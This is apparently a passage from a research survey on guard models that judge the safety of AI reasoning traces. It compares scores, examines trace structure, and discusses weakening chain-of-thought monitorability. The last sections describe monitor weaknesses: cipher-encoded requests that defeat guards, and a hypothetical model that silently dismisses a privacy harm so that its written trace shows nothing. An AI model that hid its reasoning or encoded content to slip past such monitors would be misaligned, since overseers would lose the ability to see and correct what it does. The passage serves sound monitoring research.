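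Across 18 guard models, the average F1 was 75.8 for requests, 70.5 for answers and 66.3 for traces. Fourteen of the guards scored highest on requests and lowest on traces. The other four, which were among the weaker guards, scored slightly lower on answers than on traces.

Part of the difference comes from how common unsafe text is. About 57% of the requests are unsafe, compared with 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers, and a high F1 is easier to get when more of the items are unsafe. Calling everything unsafe would score about 73 on requests, 63 on traces and 62 on answers. The average guard beats that by only about 3 points on both requests and traces, so these scores aren't evidence that traces are much harder to classify than requests. Comparing traces with answers is fairer because almost equal shares of them are unsafe, and the average guard is clearly worse on traces than on answers.

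The best guard on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 of 84.3. It missed 14% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. When the request was encoded, for instance with a simple letter-shifting cipher, its F1 dropped to 38.9.

The 18 guards don't include ReasoningShield, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained specifically on traces. *ReasoningShield* shows why such a guard might be needed. On text from Grok-3, the F1 of LlamaGuard-1, an early guard, fell from 42.1 for answers to 6.9 for traces, and five other guards also did worse on traces. A long trace can contain a usable instruction in the middle and end with a sensible refusal, which misleads a guard trained on short answers.

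ReasoningShield has two versions, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both were trained first on about 4,000 traces that three larger models had rated the same way, then on about 3,000 that those models had disagreed on. On traces with human labels (Fleiss' kappa 0.75), the larger version scored 91.8 for open models and 81.4 for commercial models. Its training data included no traces from the commercial models.

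Much of the improvement seems to come from explaining the task well. GPT-4o scored 76.0 on the open models' traces with a standard safety prompt, but 87.8 with ReasoningShield's prompt, which tells the model to go through the trace step by step. With that prompt, an ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82.5 on the commercial models' traces, slightly more than ReasoningShield.

ReasoningShield also writes an analysis that points to the risky steps. Human reviewers found that the analysis identified evidence of the risk in 89.2% of 120 risky traces. This test was easier than TRACE's word-by-word check of quotations because the reviewers could accept any passage that justified the verdict.

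Even someone who judged every trace's safety correctly would mispredict some answers. At the mismatch rates Zhou and colleagues measured, predicting that each answer is as safe as its trace would be right 78% to 80% of the time for two distilled models and 94% for GPT-OSS-20B. Better guards alone can't raise that limit for distilled models, because the errors come from the difference between the trace and the answer.

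### Structure against content

A limited search found no study that compares structural features with a content classifier on the same safe and unsafe traces. The closest results are from related tasks and are mixed.

A trace's structure helps somewhat to predict whether its answer is correct, although the comparisons with text-based methods were weak. In Fang and colleagues' coding tests, for example, errors were more common when trees had more nodes and segments, but also when traces were longer, and longer traces produce bigger trees. For safety, the sentence labels most strongly associated with harmful answers in Chacón Menke and colleagues' dataset describe content, such as details of a harmful method. Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance had no significant effect on the outcome.

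The best evidence for using argument structure comes from Yong and Bach's retrained model. It often refused after writing an excuse, so detecting excuses alone would have produced many false alarms.

Any structure that a program extracts from a trace is already in its text, so a good enough text classifier could learn to use it. The case for extracting it separately is that it may be easier to learn from. Take two short passages about a request for access to a shop's payment system:

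1. The user might be testing their own shop's security. But nothing in the request suggests that.
2. Nothing in the request suggests that the user is testing their own shop's security. But they might be.

The words are almost the same, but the first passage rejects the excuse and the second accepts it. A classifier that only counts words could hardly tell them apart. One that reads word order could learn the difference, but it might need many examples. ModernBERT's poor scores suggest that traces from a few hundred requests may not be enough. In a discourse graph, the two passages differ only in the direction of one attack link.

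But the structural predictor depends on the link between the excuse and its rebuttal, and the automatic annotators of ReasoningFlow graphs often got links wrong even in maths and science traces. If the program reverses or misses that link, the predictor gets exactly the wrong signal.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could use Feng and colleagues' method of sampling many traces for each request, then train four predictors on the same examples. Their respective inputs would be the request alone, the full text, the structural features alone, and the text with the structural features. Researchers would test the predictors on new requests and set every cut-off by the same method. If the predictor with both text and structural features beat the one with only the full text, structure would be adding something useful. If the predictor with only structural features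 did no better than the one with only the request, structure would be adding nothing.

Annotators would have to label the structure without seeing the answer, to avoid the circularity of some HarmThoughts labels. TRACE could supply some of the material, because it labels the trace and the answer separately. But two of its four models are almost unable to refuse, so a classifier could predict many answers by recognising which model wrote the trace. Researchers would need to compare only traces from the same model.

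### When the reasoning isn't written down

All the methods that read text depend on models continuing to write down their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The technical report behind that summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these changes are happening faster than the institute expected.

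Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems of up to about 6 minutes this way.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought. They call this ability an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor.

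Deciding whether to help someone read a partner's messages takes far less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem. A model that can reason without writing it out could weigh the partner's privacy, dismiss it and start planning the instructions without mentioning it. The trace would then never mention the harm, so an argument map would contain no drop-out point. The tests show only that models can reason this way when they have to, not how often they leave such considerations out when they are free to write.

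This problem affects probes less because they read activations, and the probe for s1.1-7B had some success before the trace began. But its training data came from small open models with no safety training after they learned to reason. No one has tested whether a similar probe would work on a model that reasons silently through a difficult request.
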